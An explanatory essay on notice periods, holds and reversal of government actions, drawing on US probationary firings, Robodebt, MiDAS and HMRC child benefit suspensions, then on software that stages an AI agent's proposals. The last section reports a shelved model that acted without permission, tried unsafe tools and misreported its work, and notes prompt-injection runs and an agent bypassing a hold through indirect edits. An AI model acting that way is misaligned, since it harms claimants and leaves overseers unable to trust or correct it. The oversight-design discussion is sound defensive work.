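The board and the courts also disagree about whom the civil service laws protect. In March 2026 the board held that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other "inferior officers" without restriction. The full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, agreed in June to hear that case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). Wagner's *Judge* (2026) reports that in October a New York judge, Jesse Furman, rejected the administration's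 argument that the civil service law usurps presidential power. If the board's view prevails, employees in those posts will be unable to claim back pay because their dismissals won't count as unjustified.

### The probationary dismissals of February 2025

Federal employees are usually on probation for their first year or two in a post, when they have few rights of appeal. On 20 January 2025, Charles Ezell, the acting director of the Office of Personnel Management, told agencies to send him lists of their probationary employees within four days. He noted in his memo that agencies could dismiss these employees without triggering a right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

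In mid-February OPM told agencies to dismiss probationers whom they had not identified as "mission-critical", first by the 13th and then by the 17th. It supplied a template letter with blanks for the employee's name, agency and job title, but with the reason already filled in as an agency finding "based on your performance". Agencies dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

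Nobody had looked at the probationers' performance. OPM's internal messages were about which jobs were critical, and agencies had to ask its permission to keep people. The head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, said in January that she needed all 20 of her probationers. An OPM adviser replied that it was "fine to exempt them" only after she wrote again in February, when 13 of them were working on a collision near Washington.

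Unions and non-profit groups sued on 19 February. By the end of the month, about two weeks after the main round of dismissals, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco had ruled that the directive was probably unlawful. This was far quicker than the 115 days at the NEH, and the speed did some good. The National Science Foundation had told its staff that there was "no negotiation" with OPM. On 3 March its director rehired nearly all the probationary employees it had dismissed, according to an earlier memorandum from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025).

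On 13 March Alsup ordered six agencies to offer about 16,000 people their jobs back. He said "it is a sad day" when the government fires a good employee and lies about the reason (Michigan Public (2025)). A Maryland judge also ordered reinstatements for workers in 19 states and the District of Columbia (Washington Examiner, *Unions urge Supreme Court to uphold reinstatement of 16,000 fired federal workers*).

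The Supreme Court suspended Alsup's order on 8 April, finding that the non-profit groups that had sought it probably had no standing to sue. It didn't decide whether the dismissals were lawful. An appeals court suspended the Maryland order the next day. Some agencies then dismissed people they had reinstated.

Alsup gave his final ruling on 12 September, 210 days after the letters of 14 February. He held that OPM had no power to direct the dismissals, and found no mention in the government's record of a performance problem for anyone dismissed under the directive. He wrote that he would ordinarily have returned the probationers to their posts, but declined because the Supreme Court had made "clear enough" that it would overrule such orders, and because "too much water has now passed under the bridge". Many of the employees had found new jobs, and many of the old posts had disappeared in reorganisations.

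The judge ordered the agencies to correct the personnel files by 14 November and to send each person a letter stating that the dismissal was not based on personal performance. An agency could avoid this only by swearing that it had actually assessed the individual and by providing the evidence. An agency that had rehired someone and dismissed them again could not backdate the second dismissal to the first. The ruling did not award back pay.

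The delay's effect on the employees is hard to isolate because Alsup gave the Supreme Court's attitude as a separate reason, and he might have refused reinstatement even if every post had still been open. But the delay did create a practical reason to refuse that hadn't existed in March.

The correction matters because a false record of poor performance can affect every job application a worker makes. But it costs the agencies almost nothing, and it came after employers could have seen the false record for seven months. The government has still appealed. *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that government lawyers told the Ninth Circuit on 28 August 2026 that Alsup had lacked jurisdiction and that the workers were "simply out of luck".

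The government was arguing in court that individual employees should take their complaints to the MSPB while agencies were telling the MSPB that it couldn't hear those complaints. An MSPB administrative judge let about 2,000 probationary employees from Homeland Security and the Interior Department bring their appeals as two class actions, then dismissed both for lack of jurisdiction. Constitutional Accountability Center's *DHS Probationary Employees 1 Class v. Department of Homeland Security* describes the case as now before the Federal Circuit.

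The outcome depends on whether the dismissals were a reduction in force (RIF), because the board can hear appeals over a RIF even from probationers. The judge thought they weren't, partly because the agencies had started from each employee's probationary status before looking at the position, and partly because they hadn't followed the RIF procedure. Gupta Wessler's *Brief of Petitioners* (2026), which gives the employees' side, argues that an agency can't escape the rules by failing to follow them. Interior's summary described 1,712 "positions" that "should be eliminated", and a Homeland Security official's email about the dismissals had the subject line "RIF Numbers".

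The employees' argument seems stronger, though the Federal Circuit may disagree. The judge accepted that the agencies had dismissed people to shrink the workforce, without regard to performance. If that isn't a reduction in force, an agency can avoid both the 60 days' notice and the later review by putting a false reason in a form letter.

During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, by contrast, seven agencies openly issued about 4,200 reduction-in-force notices. A judge blocked the layoffs, and the workers who had already left got their jobs back, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*. The cases differ in other ways, but the formal notices probably helped, because they made clear which procedure applied and the notice period gave the unions time to sue before most workers had left.

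### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the main test of large-scale refunds. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while claiming benefits. It took each person's annual income figure from the tax office, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and treated the result as their actual earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a student claimed benefits and earned nothing for the first half of the year, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging, which is simple division and needs no AI, spreads her income over the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits. The system would bill her for benefits she had been fully entitled to.

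People got notice and, in the early version, had 21 days to correct the figures, often by finding payslips from years before. If they didn't reply, the system used the average. So a waiting period offers little protection if the agency needs no real evidence and the person notified has to disprove the claim.

Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that debts based on averaging alone had no legal basis. The rulings weren't public, and the government didn't appeal them. It kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

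In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of that court put the unlawful debts raised against some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. In 2020 it had agreed to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. As a refund, this worked well because the agency knew who had paid and how much, and one legal error had affected every debt, so nobody had to prove an individual case.

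Compensation took much longer. Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, or about A$294 for each person who had paid. That is roughly three years' interest at 5% on the average refund, which leaves nothing to compensate for the effects of being wrongly pursued for a debt.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. The claimants were able to reopen their case and reach a second settlement only because the inquiry had obtained documents that ordinary litigation had not. In September 2025, nearly six years after the scheme stopped, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. That is about A$1,100 each if shared equally among 433,000 people.

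Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, thought a general compensation scheme would be impractical because people had suffered in different ways. She heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government cannot compensate someone who has died, even if it refunds the estate.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. If an employer's records didn't match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire to answer within ten days. Many people never saw it because it went to an online account they no longer used. MiDAS then recorded a finding of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. A person who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000.

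The agency stopped the automated findings in 2015, later reviewed 22,427 of them, and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review found an error rate of about 85% for some 40,000 findings that the software had made alone, and 44% for those in which a person had taken some part. Human involvement appears to have reduced errors, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and the error rate was still high with human involvement.

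Michigan had refunded about $21 million by 2017. The victims sued for damages in 2015, but the courts spent years deciding whether they could sue at all. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million that October, seven years after the suit began. About 3,000 people qualified for payments, which came later and averaged roughly $6,700 before lawyers' fees.

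The 3,000 were people whose money the state had seized. Most of the others whom the state had falsely accused of fraud through MiDAS got their records corrected, and refunds if they had paid, but no share of the settlement.

### Could later payment replace the delay?

Relying on later payment is more defensible than these histories suggest. A waiting period delays every action in its class, including lawful ones, while compensation goes only to people the government has wronged. If an agency withholds $300 from someone with savings and returns it with interest three months later, that person has lost very little. Delaying a million correct payments to prevent a few such errors would do more harm than good.

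This argument works best for money the government owes to people it can identify. Robodebt's refunds met that condition, and the agency could have paid them at any time in the previous four years, but the government delayed them by refusing to admit that the debts were unlawful. A legislature could shorten such delays by requiring automatic refunds, with interest, for everyone affected by the same error as soon as a court or tribunal finds it. Under such a rule, Carney's rulings would have started the refunds in 2017.

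It works much less well for jobs. The MSPB's judges decided 714 appeals on the merits in a year. At that rate, individual decisions for 25,406 probationers would take more than 35 years. The board could go faster by deciding the common legal questions once, which was the aim of the class actions, but it would still have to work out each person's lost pay and other earnings.

Many people also won't claim compensation. Suppose an agency causes 10,000 people to lose $5,000 each, or $50 million in total. If one in five claims, and each claimant recovers the $2,000 they can prove, the government pays $4 million, or 8% of the harm. The people harmed bear the other 92%, because they didn't know they could claim, had thrown away the papers, or couldn't show that a stopped payment led to their eviction. Even the $4 million is little deterrent to officials deciding whether to go ahead, since it comes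 out of public funds, probably after they have left office.

AI could make mass refunds harder if it gives a different reason for each decision, just as individually written letters could have split the NEH case into separate claims. Robodebt relied on one flawed formula, so a single ruling could be used to identify everyone it had wronged. If a language model had raised each debt for a different reason, the agency would have had to recheck every case by hand or use a second model to determine who got their money back.

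## How long a delay should last and what it costs

If an agency must give 30 days' notice before it stops a benefit, it keeps paying people who have moved abroad or lied about their income, and it may never get that money back. A legislature choosing the length of a delay has to weigh those costs against the errors the delay would catch.

### A rule for choosing the length

A delay is worth imposing if

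p × q × L > c × W,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that review during the wait catches the error, L is the loss that nobody could repair afterwards, c is the average daily cost of delay per case, and W is the number of days. L excludes anything the agency can simply refund.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of an agency's dismissals are wrong and that review during a 30-day wait would catch 60% of those errors. Suppose also that each wrongful dismissal causes $20,000 of harm that back pay doesn't cover, and that delay costs the agency $10 a day per case. The wait then prevents an average of $600 of harm per case and costs $300. If only 1% of the dismissals are wrong, it prevents an average of $120 of harm per case and still costs $300.

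The rule shows whether a particular delay is better than none. Finding the best length is harder because q depends on W. Reviewers catch more errors when they have more time, but each extra week usually adds fewer catches than the one before. The next table uses the same invented figures, plus a guess about how q rises with W.

| Days of notice | Errors caught | Cost per case | Net gain if 5% are wrong | Net gain if 1% are wrong |
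|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20% | $70 | $130 | −$30 |
| 14 | 45% | $140 | $310 | −$50 |
| 30 | 60% | $300 | $300 | −$180 |
| 60 | 66% | $600 | $60 | −$468 |

At a 5% error rate, delays of two weeks and one month have about the same net benefit, and extending the delay to two months loses most of it. At 1%, no delay in the table has a net benefit. In practice, q probably rises in jumps as the delay gets longer, for instance when there is enough time for a court to rule.

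A 5% error rate can mean either a 5% chance that a whole campaign of 10,000 dismissals is unlawful or a certainty that 500 of them are mistakes. The expected loss is the same. The unlawful campaign is easier to catch, because one ruling settles every case. But if nobody catches it, it harms 20 times as many people, and a legislature might reasonably give that extra weight. The legislature might also give more weight to a dollar lost by a family without savings than to a dollar lost by the Treasury, which the rule as written does not do.

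### The value of finding out first

Economists have a more general argument for waiting before an irreversible step. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to preserve or develop a piece of land when nobody yet knows what the preserved land will be worth. Because development can't be reversed, only preservation keeps both choices open. They showed that if better information is expected, the case for waiting is stronger than an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest.

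The same reasoning applies to an agency that wants to close an office. Suppose there is a 70% chance that nobody needs the office, in which case closing it saves $1 million, and a 30% chance that people do need it, in which case closing it causes a net loss of $2 million. The expected gain from closing it today is $100,000, so under a standard analysis the agency should go ahead. If the agency could instead wait three months, it would give up $100,000 of any savings but would find out whether people need the office. It would then close the office only if nobody needed it, and its expected gain would be 70% of $900,000, or $630,000.

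Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the theory in a form that simplifies to

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where A and B are the results of acting and not acting, and E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result if the agency learns the facts before it chooses. The second is the best average it can get by choosing now. For the office, option value is $700,000 − $100,000 = $600,000, and the expected cost of waiting takes $70,000 off that. Option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the decision-maker disliking risk. Waiting can still be a mistake, however, if it costs more than the information is worth.

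The theory assumes that somebody learns something during the delay. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in the original model, information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. A government can't count on that. If an agency gives 60 days' notice and nobody reads the replies, it knows no more on day 60 than on day one. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing where waiting can't reduce the uncertainty. Sometimes an agency learns more by acting on a few cases than by delaying them all.

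Delay can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD chapter's example of climate change, postponing action avoids spending that a government couldn't recover but allows warming that it can't reverse. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered less than more conventional questions about what the forests were worth. A legislature would probably do better to estimate p and L for a real programme than to refine the theory, and one British programme has published enough data to try.

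### The child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the United Kingdom's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Recipients must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying people who emigrated years ago. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find them.

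In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with airline data and identified those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then removed anyone whose payroll records showed they were still working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 while it asked for proof of residence, and found 61% of them ineligible.

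When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff weren't available, so it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC noticed only after the expansion had started that the Home Office search now covered five years of travel instead of one. As before, it stopped payments immediately and asked questions afterwards. For trips to most European countries, it sent claimants a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

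The travel data recorded people's intention to fly, so a family that cancelled a trip could look as if it had left for good. One family's child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Families who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and the land border also appeared never to have returned.

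By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed that 9,010 of the claimants, or 38%, were ineligible. It had cleared 14,156, or 59%, and was still examining the rest. The true error rate may be somewhat lower than 59%, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents and cleared 5,327 of them with a simplified payroll check. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a figure of "over 8000" wrongly suspended claimants, which seems to leave out those 5,327.

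HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making and that its staff had intervened manually in each suspension. Staff still wrongly suspended thousands of payments because they were working without the payroll check. BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that the chair of a parliamentary committee called dropping the check a "costly error".

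Since March 2026 HMRC has given people at least a month to reply before it suspends their benefit. If they don't reply, it allows another month after the suspension before making a final decision. It has also restored the payroll check at the start of the process.

### What a month's notice would have cost

The average family on child benefit has 1.7 children and would receive about £39.50 a week at 2026–27 rates. If HMRC had given everyone 30 days' notice in 2025, it would have paid about £170 more on each ineligible claim, or £1.5 million in total. HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million, so the notice would have cost about 2.5% of the savings.

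In the rule's terms, c × W is £64 per case and p is 59%. A month's notice was worth giving if each wrongful suspension did the family at least £180 of harm that backdated payments didn't repair. This figure assumes that the notice would have let HMRC clear 60% of the eligible families in time. With the pilot's error rate of 39%, the threshold rises to about £450.

HMRC thought the pilot's results confirmed its decision to suspend payments immediately, because most of the people it suspended turned out to be ineligible. But whether immediate suspension is justified also depends on how much harm each wrong suspension does, compared with paying an extra £170 to someone who shouldn't have it.

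The size of that harm is uncertain. HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026, an average of £63. That covers only people who asked and could show financial loss or distress, so it is weak evidence that the suspensions did little damage. Some families probably lost almost nothing once the money came back, but others lost weeks of income while they collected bank statements and letters from doctors and schools. The threshold also leaves out the work of answering more than 22,500 calls and any money HMRC could later recover from ineligible claimants. Including either would strengthen the case for notice. On balance, a month's notice was probably worth its cost in the 2025 rollout, though the decision was closer in the pilot.

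Acting without notice also delayed the programme. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, when more than 14,000 matches were waiting. It restarted in March at 50 a week, rising to 100 in April. If the same share of the waiting matches were ineligible, the four-month pause cost roughly £3.7 million in extra payments. Giving a month's notice to everyone HMRC planned to contact would have cost about £2.5 million.

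A delay may also make an agency less willing to act at all. In the 1990s the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that accumulated procedure had "ossified" US federal rulemaking, so that agencies made fewer rules and took longer over them. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee later tested the claim against records of federal rules and found much less effect than it implied. Nicholas Bagley argues more broadly that lawyers keep adding procedures that weaken government without making it fairer or more legitimate. Defenders of procedure can reply that an agency that skips it will make more mistakes and lose more court cases.

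The dispute is mainly about analysis, consultation and litigation, which take up much more of officials' time than a waiting period does. HMRC had to write to the claimants and read their evidence anyway, so giving notice changed only whether it stopped payments before doing so. A duty to review every case before acting would be much more likely to discourage an agency.

### When people can't wait, or shouldn't be warned

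Some delays hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Suppose an agency uses software to send $1,000 each to families after a flood, and 5% of the payments go to the wrong people. A 30-day wait that caught 60% of those errors would save an average of $30 per payment. The wait would be worthwhile only if a month without help cost the average family less than a dollar a day. Waiting periods therefore make sense when an agency takes something away, but rarely when it sends urgent aid.

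With fraud, the trouble is often the notice itself. Suppose an agency is 80% sure that $50,000 in a bank account came from fraud, and that half of all fraudsters would empty the account as soon as they heard from the agency. Notice then costs an expected $20,000 on the first day, and shortening the period from 30 days to three would save almost none of it. The formula needs an extra term for this, a one-off loss that comes with the warning:

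p × q × L > c × W + g,

where g is the average loss per case from what people do once they are warned. Evidence raises the same problem, since an employer who learns that inspectors are coming can delete payroll records overnight. An agency can lower g by securing the account or copying the records before it sends the notice.

For child benefit, g was close to zero. A family that had moved abroad could use the month to collect a few more payments, but it had no large sum to hide. Notice is therefore much safer for a stream of small payments than for a lump sum. The risk is different for a large fraudulent claim that an agency has not yet paid, because the agency still has the money and can check the claim first.

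Figures on unpaid tax give some idea of what longer delays cost. The National Audit Office's *HMRC makes progress on tackling tax debt* (2026) reports that taxpayers owed £43.8 billion at the end of 2025–26 and that HMRC thinks it may never collect 46% of it. About half the debt was more than a year old. Older debts are harder to recover, though partly because the people who pay easily have already paid.

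The same figures also support a short delay. Taxpayers settle nearly half of new debts within a month. Many of these taxpayers had probably forgotten the bill or were briefly short of cash. If HMRC seized money from bank accounts on the first day, it would take it from many people who were about to pay. After a month, that reason for waiting is much weaker.

### Fixing mistakes quickly instead

The main alternative to delay is to let automated systems act and to correct their errors fast. In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer (2026), who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues for this approach. He compares human review before every AI decision to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of each self-propelled vehicle. He agrees that AI can repeat one error on a large scale, but he thinks testing before launch, live monitoring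 and "circuit breakers" that halt a faulty system would control this better than a person checking each decision. Independent AI models could do some of the reviewing. He would keep human review beforehand for a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone.

Palmer quotes an opposing view from the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities. The Assembly says oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them.

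Fast correction reduces L, the unrepaired harm. If an agency can restore a wrongly stopped payment within two days, L might fall from $20,000 to $500. In the first example, 30 days' notice would then prevent only $15 of harm per case and still cost $300. Fast correction works when harm builds up day by day, but not for a disclosure or an arrest.

HMRC's experience is a useful test because it responded faster than most governments do. It changed its process within two to four weeks of noticing the problem, but this was still too slow for many families. Claimants' calls rose from 403 in the week of 22 September to 1,131 the week after. HMRC had expected more calls as it expanded, and it realised something was wrong only around the middle of October. It then opened 9,839 enquiries in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, its two busiest. If it had stopped on 13 October, more than 5,000 eligible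 families would probably have kept their payments.

A circuit breaker like the one Palmer describes might have halted the scheme sooner, but only if someone had chosen the right measure to trigger it. HMRC tracked how many claims it stopped and how much money it saved, but had no targets for how it treated claimants. Complaints about child benefit checks as a whole didn't rise. A better trigger would have been the share of suspended claimants found to be eligible, measured weekly on a random sample, with new suspensions stopping if that share passed a set level.

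Restoring payments took even longer. HMRC had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It couldn't tell the auditors the average time to reinstate payments, so it doesn't know whether it made corrections quickly.

### Fixed periods, scaled periods and immediate holds

A fixed period is the easiest to enforce because anyone can count the days. It will be too long for some cases and too short for others, but the first table suggests that this matters less than it seems, because with those figures any period from two weeks to a month gave nearly the same result. It is more important for a legislature to avoid very short or very long periods than to find the exact best length.

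Scaling the period to the risk should fit individual cases better, and Canada already scales its safeguards for automated decisions this way. The weakness is that agencies usually rate their own risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the body that advises US agencies on procedure, Karanicolas (2024) warns that risk assessments handle predictable, easily measured harms better than harms to individuals, and that they depend heavily on the spirit in which agencies carry them out. HMRC predicted before its rollout that eligible families would face a "small additional administrational burden". If the length of notice had depended on that assessment, families would probably have received no notice.

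An immediate hold stops the money but lets the agency restore it later. This suits a suspicious lump sum, for which g is high. HMRC's suspensions were also holds of this kind, and HMRC backdated the payments when it lifted them. The suspensions still caused hardship because some families were living on the money. So a statute shouldn't treat a hold as harmless just because the agency can reverse it.

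These designs can work together. A statute could require 30 days' notice before an agency stops regular income, and let the agency lengthen that period but never shorten it based on its own risk assessment. For one-off sums, the statute could allow an immediate hold that lapses after perhaps ten working days unless someone outside the agency agrees to extend it. Someone whose rent money was in the held account would still need faster access, such as a right to withdraw a fixed amount for living expenses from the first day.

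## Software that holds, stages and reverses government actions

A statute can require 30 days' notice before an agency stops a benefit, but somebody has to build that delay into the agency's software. Otherwise an AI agent with access to the payment system could end the benefit on the first day.

Suppose an AI agent has gone through a benefit programme's files and proposes to end payments to 10,000 people. This pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a program, shows how the agency could handle the proposals:

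```
cases = the agent's 10,000 proposed terminations

for each case:
    if classify(case) is "irreversible" or "unknown":
        send it to an official and leave it out of the batch
    save_prior_state(case)
    if the saved copy is incomplete:
        return it to staff and leave it out of the batch
    notify(case, reasons, how to object)
    hold(case, 30 days)               # payments continue

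keep any case with an unanswered objection on hold

stage = a random 1% of the remaining cases
release(stage)
errors = wrongful terminations found by audit or appeal

if errors >= 3:
    reverse(stage) and cancel the rest
else:
    extend to 10%, check again, then extend to everyone
```

The AI agent supplies only the list at the top. Staff and conventional software do everything else.

### Classifying each action

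The software must first determine how hard an action would be to undo. Waghmare and Sufi attach a default rule to each of their five classes. The last column of this table applies the classes to the benefits example.

| Class | What recovery takes | What an AI agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act alone | Reading a claimant's file |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then report it | Editing a draft note in the file |
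| Compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | Stopping a payment and making it up the next day |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Locking a claimant out of her online account |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone | Sending her medical records to another agency |

An action counts as restorable only if it meets all three conditions described earlier. An unrated tool counts as irreversible, and the pseudocode treats unknown actions the same way.

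Two schemes for classifying actions would treat the notice differently. Waghmare and Sufi count a message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, since deleting it can't make the reader forget it. *Revisable by Design* classes an email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a ban on irreversible automated action would block the notices that protect people, so a statute would have to exempt notices or apply only to actions that take something away.

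Waghmare and Sufi published draft ratings for 536 tools that AI agents can use. They rated 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. They compared their ratings with the labels that toolmakers supply under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Those labels can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but not as compensable. For 20 of the 481 tools they could compare, an agent following the makers' labels could have acted without the approval the draft ratings required.

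The draft ratings are also unreliable. In the AI-assisted review described earlier, Sufi kept only one of the 31 "restorable" ratings and changed 15 to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. A statute that set looser rules for restorable actions would therefore depend on the label that changed most in review.

To test the classes, Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent and worked out where their software would have paused to ask for approval. Some runs contained planted instructions meant to trick the agent into harmful actions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47. Their software would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that asks before any change to data would have paused before 18. The 11 extra pauses all came from treating a visit to a web page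 as a possible leak once the agent had read data, and they disappeared when the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading.

In this test, the extra protection would have raised the number of approval requests only slightly, from 1,895 under the simpler rule to 1,904 across 1,209 harmless runs. That is still about 1.6 requests per run. At that rate, a benefits agent handling 10,000 cases would produce nearly 16,000 requests, and an official who spent a minute on each would need more than 260 hours. Officials facing that many requests would probably stop reading them, which is a good reason to hold a whole batch and examine a sample properly.

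Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they replayed old recordings from a single AI model and didn't test how an agent or an official would behave after a pause. They say their results don't show that the ratings are accurate overall, that recovery is generally reliable, or that the system reduces real harm.

*POLAR* (2026) describes software that checks each action just before the agent takes it. The software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, and blocks the action if undoing it looks too unlikely. It doesn't rely on a fixed label, but it doesn't simulate everything the action would change.

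*Revisable by Design* deals with the related problem of a user changing the instructions while an agent is halfway through a task. It argues that once the agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, no planning can avoid the extra work of putting it right. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the paper's practical advice to build tools with an undo function and leave irreversible steps until last is sound. In the benefits example, the agency could stop a payment first and tell other programmes only after the time for appeals had passed.

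The paper also tests a method that goes back only to the first conflicting step. In 1,008 runs, this produced work of about the same quality as starting again, but threw away an average of 0.8 completed steps instead of 11.4. An agency could use the same idea if a court exempted one group of claimants halfway through a campaign. However, the test used simulated tools, and an AI model graded the results.

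The paper's "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's available tools that are harmless or reversible, would be less useful to a government. An agent with nine tools for reading files and one for ending benefits would score 0.9, even if it used that one tool 10,000 times.

### Saving the earlier state

Restoring an ordinary backup can erase newer entries, so it is safer to keep the old information in the working database.

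The simplest way to make a deletion reversible is to mark a claim as deleted without erasing it. The payment program skips marked claims, and a clerk can restore one by removing the mark. This fails if another program ignores the mark, or if a routine clean-up erases marked claims too early. If the clean-up runs after 30 days and appeals take 60, claims would be erased before their appeals were decided.

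*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that keep information from one task to the next, found that deleting a record often changes one index while summaries and other copies remain. Reviving a claim could similarly leave it open in the main database but closed in a copy that another office uses.

A more thorough method is an append-only history, in which staff and software add entries but never change old ones. The program determines a claimant's current status by reading the entries in order. To reverse a termination, a clerk adds an entry that reinstates the benefit. However, the history keeps growing, and removing old entries breaks the trail of evidence, which is a problem for an agency with a legal duty to erase personal data.

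Rebuilding records from such a history can also repeat actions in the outside world. If the program runs every "send letter" entry again, 10,000 people will get a second letter. Ding and colleagues describe research showing that restoring an agent to a saved state can repeat an action already taken or revive a permission that should have lapsed. In the benefits example, the agent might regain permission to end payments after a court had withdrawn that permission.

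A database can also store both the date a fact became true and the date somebody entered it. Suppose a woman receives a benefit of $400 a month. On 1 March the agency records that she started a job on 1 January, and gives notice that it will end her benefit and reclaim $800 for January and February. On 20 March, during the hold, she proves that the job began on 1 March.

| Job start date on record | Entered | Replaced |
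|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 March | 20 March |
| 1 March | 20 March | Still current |

The agency can now see that it should drop the $800 bill but may still end the benefit from March. An appeals judge can see what the agency believed when it sent the notice. If the database had overwritten the first date, nobody could have explained the bill.

Keeping both dates doesn't correct decisions that relied on the wrong one. If a housing office read "1 January" on 10 March and cut the woman's rent support, somebody has to find that decision and reopen it. This is easy only if the housing office recorded which facts it used. Ding and colleagues found that systems that replace a fact seldom recheck the conclusions they based on it.

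### Holding the action outside the model

A hold queue is a list of planned actions, each with a release time. The agency keeps paying until that time has passed and staff have answered any objection. If the hold ended after 30 days regardless of objections, slow reviews could defeat its purpose. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 people object, and five reviewers each answer eight objections a day on weekdays. After 30 days they would have answered fewer than 900, and the agency would cut off more than 1,000 people without reading their objections.

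A hold written into an AI agent's instructions, such as "Wait 30 days before ending any benefit," works only if the agent follows its instructions, and developers can't yet guarantee that. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, says the model had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission, had sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and had at times failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done.

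These were a company's tests of an unreleased model, so they don't show how often an agent would break a hold in a government office. But the two faults would be especially harmful together, because an agent that ended a benefit early might also report that it was still waiting. Better training may not fully solve this, because developers also want agents that keep going when they hit an obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

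The agency should therefore give the AI agent an account that can submit proposals but can't change payments. A separate, conventional program would hold the password to the payment system and check the release time in a table that the agent can't edit. If that program crashed, payments would continue. This design doesn't restrain the agency itself, because officials who control the payment system could still switch the hold off.

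The hold also has to cover actions taken indirectly. Suppose the agent can't end a benefit but can update a claimant's recorded income. If it enters a figure above the eligibility limit, the regular payment run will stop the benefit without any termination entering the queue. The hold should therefore apply to any change that would reduce a payment.

Something other than the agent should also check the result. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a prototype in which the user lists what should change and what must stay the same. After the agent has acted, a separate AI verifier uses fresh screenshots to check whether the agent met both requirements. For the first stage of the benefits campaign, the verifier would check that 100 people's payments had stopped and that nobody else's had. In a study of the prototype, the 37 participants felt more in control and more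 trusting when using it, although the study kept the agents' results identical. Officials might likewise trust such a system more than its results justify.

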